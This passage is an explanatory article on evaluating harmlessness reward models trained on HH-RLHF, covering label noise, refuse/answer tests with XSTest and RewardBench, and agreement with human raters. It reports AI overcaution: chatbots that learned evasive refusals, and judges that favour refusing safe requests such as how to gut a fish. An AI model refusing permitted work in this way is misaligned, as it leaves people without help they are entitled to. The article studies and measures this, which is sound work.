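Suppose a worker asks how to get revenge on a neighbour. One candidate response gives advice, and the other asks what happened and suggests ways to settle the dispute. The worker clicks on the advice because it is more harmful, and the conversation continues from there. The better response enters the dataset as the "chosen" half of that one pair, but nobody replies to it, so the dataset has no examples of how a calm assistant copes when the worker pushes back. By the third or fourth turn, both candidates follow a history in which the assistant has already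 gone along with the worker, and a language model tends to continue in the manner of the text before it. The lack of guidance that Bai and colleagues regretted is therefore mainly a problem beyond the first turn.

The labels are probably least informative when both responses are good. A worker who has to pick the more harmful of a curt refusal and a kind explanation has little basis for choosing, and Anthropic may well have removed many such pairs when it discarded the weakest preferences. But someone using the reward model to compare two well-behaved chatbots needs it to judge these pairs correctly.

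Bai and colleagues measured their own reward models' accuracy on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They offered several explanations, including that the models may have had too few very good responses to learn from and that good responses may be hard to tell apart.

More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. If workers treat a bare refusal as the least harmful response possible, a chatbot can easily learn to refuse and will struggle to score higher with any other response. Anthropic's early chatbots learned to be overly cautious from such scores.

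### How Anthropic changed the instructions

By the time of *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic had changed its instructions to raters. They were still to put harmlessness first, but if two responses were equally harmless, they were to prefer a thoughtful one that explained its objections over an evasive one.

The new instruction applied only to tests that compared finished chatbots. The reward models behind Anthropic's "HH" chatbots learned from the earlier labels, and the researchers wrote that these labels had "likely caused" the models to reward evasiveness. HH-RLHF contains the earlier labels, so reward models trained on it today learn from them too.

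Under the new instruction, the HH chatbot's harmlessness rating fell in the later stages of training, and the researchers suspected that the chatbot was becoming more evasive. Its lead over a chatbot trained only to be helpful was also much smaller than in Bai and colleagues' earlier tests. The raters were also different, from a company called Surge AI, which may explain some of the difference.

On an absolute measure, the same chatbot became steadily less harmful. Anthropic trained a harm regressor on attackers' 0-to-4 ratings and used it to score responses to 64 hand-picked prompts. Evasive replies do well on this scale because they give an attacker nothing. The researchers cautioned that workers may apply the scale differently. Even so, the same training run could count as progress or decline depending on which question the raters had answered. An HH-RLHF reward model is trained on answers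 to a question that gave workers no reason to mark evasiveness down.

### How noisy the labels are

Some labels are also plain mistakes, and the available estimates of how many there are measure quite different things.

The simplest way to check the labels is to have someone else judge the same pairs. Anthropic's researchers did this for roughly 320 pairs and agreed with the workers on 63% of them. If both sides were equally fallible and made their mistakes independently, each would be wrong about a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough, because the pairs came from both parts of the dataset and people can disagree about harm without either being mistaken. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample was unusually difficult.

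*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the label noise at 38.97%. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags a label when a classifier's predictions suggest it is wrong. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples.

The second of those numbers is exactly twice 160,800, the number of training pairs that Chehbouni and colleagues counted in the full dataset. Pan and colleagues therefore probably treated each response as a separate item, with "chosen" meaning good and "rejected" meaning bad. That would fit the rest of their paper, in which they train reward models on ratings of single responses. The preferred reply to the detective would then have the label "good". A classifier that confidently labels it "bad" would be right, and Cleanlab would count the original label as noise even though the worker made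 no mistake.

Their estimates are between 1.4% and 6.1% for three datasets with ratings of individual responses. The only other high estimate, 47.8%, is for a dataset of preferences between Reddit comments. So a good part of the 38.97% probably comes from treating a relative label as an absolute one.

In any case, the figure shouldn't be quoted as the error rate of the harmlessness labels. If each response was a separate item, only about 85,000 items came from the harmless part. Even if Cleanlab had flagged all of them, more than 40,000 flags would have been on items from the helpful part.

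*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) added noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs, then measured how well the resulting reward models did. With 30% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, models built on four base models kept between 79% and 93% of their best accuracy. These percentages overstate the models' robustness, because guessing gets half the pairs right. A model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall to about 55% if it kept 79% of that, only five percentage points above chance.

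There is a simple reason why random flips do limited damage. Let q be the probability that a worker prefers response A to response B, and let p be the share of labels flipped. The probability that the label favours A becomes

q′ = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = p + (1 − 2p)q

If q is 0.9 and p is 0.3, then q′ is 0.66. Response A is still preferred, as it would be for any p below 0.5, but the corresponding score gap shrinks from 2.2 points to about 0.7. Random noise therefore reduces an ideal reward model's score gaps without reversing its ranking, although a real model trained on limited data will make more mistakes.

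Shen and colleagues saw this loss of confidence in practice. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, and they did so sooner for HH-RLHF than for some other datasets. They took this as a hint that HH-RLHF had more noise to begin with, but the result doesn't give a noise rate. They also found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair are often more alike than those in UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written labels. Such similar responses would lead even careful workers to disagree.

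None of this offers much reassurance about the problems in the audit. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of pairs, but a preference for empty replies pushes the model in the same direction every time, so collecting more pairs only reinforces it. On RewardBench's safety tasks, Shen and colleagues got better results from 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF examples than from 140,000 HH-RLHF ones.

### How to audit a sample of training pairs

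Anyone who trains a judge, or has access to its training data, can repeat the useful part of the audit in a few days.

1. Draw 400 pairs at random from the exact data that trained the judge. A sample of this size usually puts a percentage within 5 points of its true value. Note how far into the conversation each pair comes.
2. Hide the labels, shuffle each pair, and classify both responses as acceptable, empty or harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues classified only the preferred ones, which can't show what each of them beat. Add a category for normal answers to innocent requests, and rate the severity of each prompt.
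3. Have a second person classify at least 100 of the pairs independently. If the two agree much less than 70% of the time, tighten the definitions and start again.
4. Reveal the labels and count each combination. The pairs to look at first are those with one acceptable response and one empty one. If workers chose the acceptable response only about half the time, the judge had no reason to learn that an explanation is better than an empty reply. There may be only a handful of these pairs in the sample, in which case it is worth drawing more until there are at least 30.
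5. Repeat the count for prompts that name a group of people, and again for later turns. If empty responses win more often when a prompt names a particular group, test whether the judge favours refusals to safe questions about that group before using it.

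## Testing whether the score measures harm or refusal

A measure has construct validity if it tracks what it is named after rather than something that usually accompanies it. On red-teaming prompts, the harmless response is usually also a refusal, so good results don't show whether the judge rewards harmlessness or refusal. An evaluator can separate the two by adding requests that are safe to answer. The judge should score the refusal higher when the request is harmful and the answer higher when the request is safe. The evaluator needs to report these results separately, because a judge that always scores refusals higher will get every pair with a harmful request right.

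### The refuse/answer test

The usual source of safe requests that sound dangerous is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which Chehbouni and colleagues used to test their chatbots. It includes questions such as how to gut a fish or build a weapon in Minecraft. Röttger and colleagues also made small edits to the safe questions to make unsafe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. An early version of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot fully refused 38% of the safe questions. Röttger and colleagues concluded that such chatbots are too sensitive to particular words. A reward model can have the same weakness.

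*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) turned these prompts into pairs, each with one refusal and one answer. The refusal should score higher in 154 pairs and the answer in 250. Random scoring would get about 50% of each kind right.

Tanwar and Atanasova ran this test on their 54 reward models. They had trained each of six small base models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the SmolLM2 family, separately on the harmless part of HH-RLHF, the helpful part, and both parts together, using three random seeds for each combination.

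| Training data | Correct when refusing is right | Correct when answering is right | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 98.67% | 5.76% | 52% |
| Both parts | 86.08% | 63.91% | 75% |
| Helpful only | 11.51% | 91.36% | 51% |

The harmless-only models are 99% accurate when tested on harmful prompts alone. Their accuracy drops to 52%, barely better than chance, when harmful and safe prompts are weighted equally. Their errors are systematic, because they gave the refusal the higher score on 94% of safe requests, whereas random guessing would do so on half.

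The share of harmful requests on which the refusal wins, minus the share of safe requests on which it wins, measures how much a judge's choice depends on whether the request is harmful. A perfect judge scores 100 points, and a judge that ignores the request scores 0. The harmless-only models score 98.67 − 94.24, or about 4 points, the helpful-only models score 3, and the mixed models score 50. The harmless-only models prefer refusal and the helpful-only models prefer compliance, but the danger of the request has little effect on either preference.

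The pattern also holds for responses from other sources. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 157 answer pairs, each matching a normal GPT-4o reply with one from GPT-4o instructed to be overcautious. For 284 harmful prompts, it also has refusal pairs, which match a GPT-4o refusal with an uncensored model's output. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmless-only models got 97% of the refusal pairs and 12% of the answer pairs right, while the mixed models got 84% and 58%. This check is only partly independent because the safe prompts again come from XSTest.

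Adding the helpful data reduced the mixed models' bias towards refusing, but it also made them more likely to reward a dangerous answer. RewardBench also includes 100 requests for dangerous content and 100 for offensive content, all of which call for a refusal. The mixed models scored the refusal higher on 87% of the offensive requests but only 42% of the dangerous ones. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, a harder successor in which the judge must pick the best of several responses, they got 33% right, compared with 70% for the harmless-only models.

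### How a chatbot that refuses everything would rank

These percentages can be used to rank chatbots. Suppose three chatbots each get equal numbers of harmful and safe requests. One refuses every request, another refuses only the harmful ones, and the third answers them all. If their responses resemble those in the XSTest pairs, and a tie counts as half a win, their win rates are as follows.

| Judge | Refuses everything vs. refuses selectively | Refuses everything vs. answers everything | Refuses selectively vs. answers everything | Ranked first |
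|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless-only | 72% | 96% | 74% | Refuses everything |
| Mixed | 43% | 61% | 68% | Refuses selectively |
| Helpful-only | 29% | 10% | 31% | Answers everything |

For example, the first two chatbots both refuse the harmful requests, so they tie on that half, which counts as 50%. On the safe half, the harmless-only judge favours the refusal 94.24% of the time. The average of the two halves is about 72%.

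The harmless-only judge therefore ranks the least useful chatbot first. An evaluation with only harmful prompts would not show this, because the chatbot that refuses everything and the one that refuses selectively would behave the same way.

### Where the preference for refusing comes from

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the models. In each model, they set to zero the output of the 10% of neurons (the small computing units in a network) that were most active on the relevant training data. In the harmless-only models, accuracy fell by 27 points on requests that should be refused and rose by 27 points on requests that should be answered. In the helpful-only models, it rose by 16 points on requests that should be refused and fell by 21 points on those that should be answered.

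This suggests that the same neurons produce both correct and mistaken refusals. After the change, the harmless-only models still favoured the refusal on 71% of harmful requests and 67% of safe ones, so the difference remained about 4 points. The neurons seem to favour refusals in general and carry little information about whether the request is harmful.

Another explanation is that switching off a tenth of a network's most active neurons may damage the network generally, which would push both results towards 50%. Switching off random neurons had less effect, so the choice of neurons matters, but that does not rule out general damage. The effect was also nearly absent in GPT-2 large, where neither XSTest result changed by as much as 2 points.

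In their other experiments, the important neurons in the harmless-only and helpful-only models overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly selected neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered its average accuracy on eight safety tests by 10 points, while switching off the neurons specific to either objective lowered it by about 1 point or less.

The researchers then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-objective model into the mixed one. They scored each test +1 if the two copies changed the result in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The average score on the safety tests was −0.5 for the shared neurons and about +0.4 for random neurons. On the helpfulness tests, both averages were close to zero.

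Tanwar and Atanasova call this conflict "alignment tension". Their results fit a simple explanation in which the harmlessness data trains a model to reward refusing, the helpfulness data trains it to reward complying, and the model uses many of the same neurons for both. If so, the tension comes at least partly from the data. A dataset with more safe requests that sound dangerous, and more good answers to them, would give a model more examples for learning to tell such requests from harmful ones.

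### Whether a larger judge would do better

The largest of the 54 models has 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Bai and colleagues found that larger mixed reward models handled both helpfulness and harmlessness better, so the results above may overstate the problem for a large judge.

As the mixed SmolLM2 models increased in size from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, their accuracy rose from 70% to 98% when refusing was right, but only from 66% to 68% when answering was right. Larger harmless-only models were worse when answering was right. Their accuracy fell from 8% to 4% with SmolLM2 and from 7% to 3% with GPT-2.

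The public judges are also small. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmless-only versions of GPT-2 large, the base of Ray2333's harmless model, ranked 99.35% of the refusal pairs correctly but only 3.20% of the answer pairs. They also ranked 72% of held-out harmless pairs from HH-RLHF correctly, so a model can have respectable accuracy on that dataset and still fail this test. Ray2333's model may do somewhat better or worse, but we can't assume that it passes.

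A judge can do well on both the refusal pairs and the answer pairs. Lambert and colleagues found that the reward model Starling-RM-34B got 97% of the refusal pairs and 94% of the answer pairs right. ArmoRM, with only 8 billion parameters, got 100% and 87%. In *CARMO* (2024), GPT-4o got 97% and 95% when prompted to act as a judge. Size alone isn't enough, though. UltraRM, with 13 billion parameters, got 95% of the answer pairs right but only 66% of the refusal pairs, and it favoured a refusal on just 18% of the dangerous requests. Lambert and colleagues attribute this to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

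The overall safety scores on RewardBench's leaderboard are a poor substitute for the two separate results, because a refusal is the correct response in most of the pairs they average. The paper lists 154 XSTest pairs where the correct response is a refusal and 250 where it is an answer, but its published averages can be reproduced only if those two weights are swapped. With the swapped weights, a judge that always favoured the refusal would score 79%, so neither the 75% scored by OpenAssistant's v2 model nor the 82% scored by Peking University's cost model shows whether the judge can recognise a safe request.

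Another model on the leaderboard, hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b, was trained on HH-RLHF, judging by its name. It scored 35%, which means it got at most 44% of the refusal pairs right, even if it got every answer pair wrong. So two judges that papers describe as "trained on HH-RLHF" could have opposite biases, and a reader needs to know which parts of the dataset each one was trained on.

### Whether a refusal is harmless by definition

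A defender of the harmless-only judge could reply that a refusal deserves a high harmlessness score because it contains nothing dangerous, and that usefulness should be measured separately. Röttger and colleagues accept part of this argument when they describe a chatbot that refuses everything as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless".

But this defence only justifies a tie. Explaining how to gut a fish is harmless too, so a judge of harmlessness alone should not consistently prefer either the explanation or a refusal. Yet the harmless-only models score the refusal higher on 94% of safe requests. To defend that, one would have to argue that almost any answer carries slightly more risk than none. This may be strictly true, but an evaluator can still test what the score measures by comparing the average gap on safe and harmful requests. If a refusal beats a fish-gutting guide by 0.1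 points and a bomb-making guide by 5, the score still measures something close to harm, but if the gaps are similar, it mostly measures refusal.

Refusals can also do harm. Someone who asks about the symptoms of an overdose may need the answer quickly. A chatbot that refuses safe questions about some ethnic groups more often than others treats people unequally. A definition of harm based only on the content of the response leaves these harms out.

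Someone who accepts the narrow definition can still use the judge, but only for a narrower claim. A higher average score on red-teaming prompts can support the claim that one chatbot's responses to those prompts contained less harmful content, if someone has read a sample of the responses. Claims that the chatbot is safer in general use or better at recognising danger also need results on safe requests. If a new version scores higher on harmlessness but also refuses more safe requests, a fair summary would mention both.

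### What else the score rewards

The refuse/answer test compares whole responses, which differ in many ways besides refusal. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, tried to separate these influences. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every response in HH-RLHF for features such as whether it was harmless, was helpful or refused the request. They then fitted the equation

score = prompt effect + β₁ × harmless + β₂ × helpful + β₃ × refusal + … + error

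Each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't, except for tone, which has more than two levels. Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the others stay the same. The prompt effect absorbs the unknown shift f(x).

Revel and colleagues applied this to two OpenAssistant reward models, one trained without HH-RLHF and the v2 model trained with it.

| Feature of the response | Points without HH-RLHF | Points with HH-RLHF |
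|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Breaks someone's privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |

The v2 model rewards harmlessness more than any other feature. But a refusal scores 0.61 points higher than a non-refusal that is equally harmless and helpful. If the two responses don't otherwise differ, this corresponds to a predicted 65% probability that the refusal is preferred. The negative value for coherence is odd, but it is consistent with the dataset, where many of the preferred responses fail to answer.

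These numbers also give a rough prediction for the refuse/answer test. On a safe request, a helpful answer gains 1.08 points and a refusal gains 0.61, so the answer should score about 0.5 points higher. On a harmful request, a refusal gains 2.70 and a harmful but helpful answer gains 1.08, so the refusal should score about 1.6 points higher. If the equation is right, this judge favors the correct response in both cases, but by a much smaller margin on safe requests. An answer to a safe request that was only slightly helpful might score lower than a refusal.

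The labels are the weak point of this method. GPT-4 Turbo marked about 6% of the preferred responses as harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues audited the harmless part by hand and found a share of 43.7%, which would be at least 11% of the whole dataset. When Revel and colleagues relabelled 1% of the data with two smaller models, the results agreed well on harmlessness, less well on helpfulness, and sometimes not at all on eloquence and tone. The values for harmlessness and refusal are therefore more reliable than the value for eloquence.

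They also tested whether wording alone could change the v2 model's choice. They had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs with different vocabulary and grammar but the same meaning. After the rewriting, the judge agreed with the human choice in 71% of pairs, down from 74%. Of the features they examined, only tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the judge would switch from a correct choice to an incorrect one rose by roughly a tenth when the preferred response became less positive, and by a similar amount when the rejected one became more positive. These effects are small, but many comparisons between chatbots are also decided by small differences, so a chatbot with a warmer tone could score slightly better with this judge without being any safer.

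### Running a small version

The RewardBench pairs are public, so anyone with access to the judge can run the refuse/answer test by scoring 808 responses in the layout the judge expects and counting the correct choices in each part. The two parts have 154 and 250 pairs, so the results will usually be within about 8 points of the values for a much larger set of similar prompts, which is precise enough to tell 6% from 64%.

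XSTest's questions are short and rather artificial, so it helps to add 50 safe requests from the chatbot's real users, each with a good answer and a polite refusal. Refusals also tend to be shorter than answers, so a judge that scores short text higher would look biased towards refusing. Liu and colleagues dealt with such effects by writing each response in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and comparing all nine combinations. A quick check needs only two combinations, a long refusal against a short answer and a short refusal against a long answer. If the refusal wins equally often in both, length is not the main cause of the bias.

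The regression can be scaled down as well. Collect two responses to each of a few hundred prompts, about half of them safe, and label each response as harmless or not, helpful or not, and a refusal or not. Subtracting one response from the other removes the prompt effect:

difference in score = a × difference in harmless + b × difference in helpful + c × difference in refusal + error

Any spreadsheet can fit this equation, with the intercept set to zero. The estimate of c depends on pairs in which only one response refuses, so the sample should include at least 50 of them. It also needs some refusals that offer useful alternatives and some replies that neither refuse nor help. Otherwise "refusal" and "unhelpful" will be nearly the same label, and the regression can't separate their effects.

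The result shows how much of a reported improvement might come from refusing alone. If c is 0.6 and a new chatbot refuses 20 percentage points more often than the old one, the extra refusals raise its average score by about 0.12, even if its responses are no less harmful. A reported improvement of 0.15 would then come mostly from the extra refusals.

Labelling refusals by hand is best. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) reports that a search for stock phrases missed some of its chatbots' refusals, so its researchers used GPT-4 to identify refusals on XSTest instead. People find the task fairly easy, at least on short questions. Röttger and colleagues had two people label each response as a full refusal, a partial refusal or an answer, and the pair agreed at least 93% of the time for every chatbot. Partial refusals need their own category because a response can open with an apology and still give the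 requested instructions.

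## Measuring agreement with human raters

A reward model can pass the refuse/answer test and still rank two responses to a harmful request differently from how most people would. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare the model's choices with those of human raters, and the result depends on who the raters are and what they compare.

| Whose judgment | What agreement would show | Usual measure |
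|---|---|---|
| The crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF | The model learned what its labels had to teach | Pair accuracy and calibration |
| Other people | The score reflects more than one small group's taste | Cohen's kappa |
| Experts in the subject of the request | The score tracks real danger as well as alarming wording | Cohen's kappa |
| People comparing whole chatbots | The judge puts the safer chatbot first | Rank correlation |

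Developers usually report pair accuracy on HH-RLHF's own test pairs. But a claim that one chatbot is safer than another depends on how the reward model ranks chatbots, and pair accuracy doesn't establish whether that ranking is correct.

### The crowdworkers who made the labels

Pair accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the judge scores the "chosen" response higher. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, trained two reward models on the harmless part of HH-RLHF. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model got 75.3% of the test pairs right, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model got 75.0%. Tanwar and Atanasova's GPT-2 large, trained only on harmlessness data, got 72% with about a tenth as many parameters. The set-ups differ, but the small gain from the larger models suggests that something other than model size is limiting accuracy.

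Even 75% somewhat overstates agreement, because Anthropic left ties and the weakest preferences out of the dataset. Comparisons between two well-behaved chatbots will include many such close calls.

Pair accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Calibration measures whether the judge's confidence, as shown by that gap, matches its accuracy. An evaluator groups the pairs by score gap and compares the share of correct choices in each group with the share that the gap predicts, such as 73% for a gap of 1. Bai and colleagues found that their helpful-only reward models were very well calibrated and that their mixed ones were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right a little more often than their score gaps predicted. These results may not hold for a harmless-only model, so its calibration should be checked separately.

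A model that is well calibrated in one test may be poorly calibrated on other responses, and Bai and colleagues found that calibration got worse at high scores. A calibrated model's probabilities also reflect the workers' mistakes. If one worker in five would pick the wrong response in a pair, the model should give the better response a probability of only 80%, even if the answer is obvious to an expert.

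### Other people

The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers rests on only about 320 test pairs, which gives a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 320) ≈ 0.053

so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 68%. Two people choosing at random would agree on half the pairs, so Cohen's kappa is

κ = (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26

The margin of error puts kappa between about 0.15 and 0.37, which is low.

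About 31% of the comparisons Anthropic had collected by then were about harmlessness, so a random sample of 320 from both parts of the dataset would contain about 100 of them. With 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 9 points. The 63% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much people agree about harm specifically.

Bai and colleagues compared their reward models with crowdworkers and researchers on the same pairs of responses. The models agreed most with the crowdworkers, whose choices they had been trained to predict. But the largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This is plausible because a model trained on thousands of choices can average out some of individual workers' mistakes.

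The reward models did better on Anthropic's HHH evaluation, a set of comparisons that tests for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. They got 86% right, while a separate research group had reported an average human score of 75%. Anthropic wrote both the evaluation's correct answers and the instructions for labelling the training data, so the higher score doesn't show that the models are better judges than people. The three pairs on which the model was confidently wrong all involved honesty. In one, it strongly preferred a fluent but subtly inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections to an admission of ignorance. Anyone who counts confident falsehoods as harmful should test for this weakness separately.

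Their other outside check, on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, used only the first AI response in each conversation. The lower scores for harmful responses therefore don't show whether such responses also score lower in later turns, where much of the worst behaviour in red-teaming conversations occurs.

People also disagree about whole conversations. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 red-teaming transcripts and rate from 0 to 4 how successfully the attacker got the assistant to say something bad. Half the transcripts came from a prompted assistant and half from one trained with RLHF. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for more than two raters.

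| Ratings compared | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers, full scale | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers, success (3 or 4) or failure | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only, success or failure | 0.55 |

Attackers reported success about 35% of the time. If reviewers judged attacks successful at the same rate, two of them would agree by chance on 54.5% of transcripts (0.35² + 0.65²), and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that they agreed on about 80%. Ganguli and colleagues call the agreement "poor to fair".

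In the same study, the reward model's lowest score in a conversation tended to fall as the attacker's self-rated success rose, but scores varied widely among conversations with the same rating. Using the average score in each conversation instead of the lowest made little difference to the results. Given how much the trained reviewers disagreed, even a good judge would match a single attacker's rating only loosely. The average of several reviewers' ratings would be a better basis for comparison.

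Crowdworkers may also be unable to tell a dangerous response from one that only looks dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether the workers who asked for instructions to make bombs or methamphetamine knew enough about weapons and chemistry to evaluate the answers. They suggested asking specialist organisations to do the testing in such subjects. A worker without this knowledge will probably mark the more detailed recipe as more harmful even if it wouldn't work, and a reward model trained on that choice may do the same. Comparing the model with more crowdworkers would not reveal the mistake, because they would make it too. Checking the model's judgments on weapons or medical advice therefore requires raters who are qualified in that subject.

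### How noisy labels limit agreement

When the human labels contain mistakes, a judge can lose points for being right. Let j be the probability that the judge prefers the less harmful response, and l the probability that the label does. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = j × l + (1 − j) × (1 − l)

A judge that is right 90% of the time, checked against labels that are right 80% of the time, agrees with them in 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% of pairs. Even a perfect judge would reach only 80%. Rearranging the formula gives the judge's accuracy from the observed agreement:

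j = (agreement + l − 1) / (2l − 1)

| If the labels are right this often | A judge with 75% pair accuracy is right this often |
|---|---|
| 75% | 100% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 85% | 86% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 75% |

A pair accuracy of 75% could therefore come from an excellent judge or a mediocre one. Noise also makes judges look more alike. If the labels are right 80% of the time, a real 10-point difference in accuracy between two judges is measured as only 6 points.

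The formula depends on the judge's mistakes being independent of the mistakes in the labels, but a judge trained on the same workers' choices has probably picked up some of their habits. In the example where the judge is wrong on 10% of pairs and the labels are wrong on 20%, the two agree on 90% of pairs if all the judge's mistakes fall on pairs with a wrong label and on 70% if none do, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases.

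Buyl and colleagues provide some evidence that the mistakes overlap. They asked GPT-4o which response in each pair in the harmlessness test set better followed each of 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty or avoiding racism and sexism. When at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other, the workers' labels went against this consensus 28.9% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the Llama-3 reward model and 22.9% for the Mistral one. Training seems to have averaged out some of the workers' random mistakes.

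If the remaining departures from the consensus were independent, however, the Llama-3 model would agree with the workers on only about 62% of these pairs, whereas its accuracy on the whole test set was 75%. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, and GPT-4o's reading of the principles isn't a definitive standard of harm. Still, the gap suggests that the model also learned some of the workers' systematic departures, and copying those raises a judge's pair accuracy.

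A judge can also make similar choices to human raters for different reasons. Buyl and colleagues used the response pairs in which principles conflicted to infer how the workers and each judge ranked the principles by importance. The Llama-3 model put 14% of all pairs of principles in the opposite order from the workers, compared with about 20% for the Mistral model and 28% for OpenAssistant's v2 model. The standard errors are 5 to 6 points, so only the largest difference deserves much weight. OpenAssistant's model went against the consensus about as rarely as the other two, so that measure alone would not have revealed its different priorities.

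### Replacing the labels with GPT-4's

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024; a different group from the Liu and colleagues who made RM-Bench) tried to remove the noise in HH-RLHF by relabelling it. They asked GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better, and sorted the pairs into six categories. The table shows the result for the harmless test pairs.

| Category | Meaning | Pairs |
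|---|---|---|
| Same | GPT-4 picked the worker's preferred response at least three times | 799 |
| Opposite | GPT-4 picked the other response at least three times | 485 |
| Toxic | The preferred response was itself toxic | 903 |
| Vague | GPT-4 was split two against two | 116 |
| Empty | One response was blank | 4 |
| Repetitive | The two responses were identical | 0 |

Liu and colleagues kept only the "same" and "opposite" pairs and tested ten models that other researchers had used as reward models. Accuracy on the cleaned harmless pairs ranged from 45% for a model built on GPT-J, which is worse than guessing, to 77% for Starling-34B. These models are now old, but the result was a useful warning at the time. They pointed out that few alignment papers had reported their reward models' accuracy, although many used those models for evaluation.

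The exact accuracies are less convincing because GPT-4 disagreed with the workers on 38% of the remaining pairs, and the cleaned dataset appears to treat GPT-4's choice as correct. If so, a judge that matched every worker's choice would score only 62%, and a score of 77% would show agreement with GPT-4 more than with people.

GPT-4's choices also reflected more than harm. It was prompted to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, so a more useful but riskier response could win. It was also told to make no choice when both responses were harmful. Discarding the toxic category removed 39% of the harmless test pairs, including many in which a worker had to pick the lesser of two harms, a choice that a judge of badly behaved chatbots needs to get right.

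The prompt template also listed the worker's preferred response first. Language models sometimes favour the first response, which would have inflated the "same" category. Buyl and colleagues swapped the order to guard against this bias, and GPT-4o's answer changed in only 0.7% of cases on HH-RLHF. However, GPT-4o is a newer model and was answering a narrower question.

Liu and colleagues then compared two of the reward models, Starling-34B and GPT-J, with human raters. Three postgraduates scored responses from a chatbot on harmlessness, helpfulness, accuracy, completeness and fluency. The researchers divided each part of the dataset into five shards and compared the average human and reward-model scores in each shard. Starling-34B's averages followed the human averages reasonably well, while GPT-J's followed them poorly.

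Five points per part are too few to establish much. If the measured correlation is 0.8, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from about −0.3 to 0.99. Pooling points from different parts doesn't solve this, because an average difference between helpful and harmless prompts could create a correlation even if the judge couldn't rank responses to either kind of prompt. The human score also mixed five qualities, so a judge could match it by recognising fluent writing.

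### Why agreement falls on better and newer responses

Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on three sets of helpfulness data, each from better chatbots than the last. Its accuracy was 74% on responses from the early assistant, 70% on those chosen by rejection sampling, and 67% on those from the RLHF-trained policies.

Good responses are hard for people to tell apart too, so part of the drop may come from the labels. A judge that stayed 90% accurate would produce these three results if label accuracy fell from 80% to 75% and then 71%. If the labels stayed 80% accurate, the judge's accuracy would have to fall from 90% to 83% and then 78%. Pair accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, but several independent labels for each pair could.

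This reward model was trained on some data from each of the three phases, whereas a harmless-only judge is trained on no responses from RLHF-trained policies.

The best evidence on harmlessness for newer responses comes from *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models. It uses 1,021 red-teaming prompts, mostly from real conversations, with responses from 14 language models of varying quality. GPT-4 scored each response out of five, and pairs with different scores became test questions. The benchmark includes pairs in which both responses are harmless but one is better, which a simple refuse/answer test would not.

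The best judge, GPT-4o, got 81% of the harmlessness pairs right, and the best dedicated reward model, Starling-34B, got 80%. GPT-4o's lead may be partly because GPT-4, a closely related model, wrote the labels. ArmoRM did very well on the refuse/answer test but got only 66% right here, so recognising when to refuse is evidently not enough to rank newer responses well.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a judge could pick a good response out of a list with at least two worse ones. Guessing would succeed at most a third of the time. GPT-4o was right 68% of the time and ArmoRM 50%. This test is closer to how a developer uses a judge to select the best of several responses, since rating any one of the worse responses above the good one leads to the wrong choice.

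Human agreement again limits what these scores can show. When three people compared a sample of pairs with no ties allowed, GPT-4's harmlessness labels matched their choices 78% of the time. The figure for RewardBench was 89%, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to its simpler choice between a refusal and a harmful response. High agreement on such easy pairs does not establish how often labels would match human choices on harder pairs.

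Averages also hide large differences between types of harm. The leading judges did well on non-violent crime and specialised advice but poorly on privacy and intellectual property. On sexual content, some exceeded 70% while others did worse than chance. An evaluator also can't infer a judge's harmlessness performance from its helpfulness performance, since the correlation between the two rankings was −0.57 among the ten best judges. The leaderboard included no harmless-only HH-RLHF model, so anyone using such a model would have to run the benchmark on it.

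### Rankings of whole chatbots

A judge that makes many mistakes can still rank two chatbots correctly if its mistakes affect both equally. Suppose people prefer chatbot B's response to chatbot A's in 55% of pairs. If the judge is right 80% of the time whichever response is better, it gives B the win in

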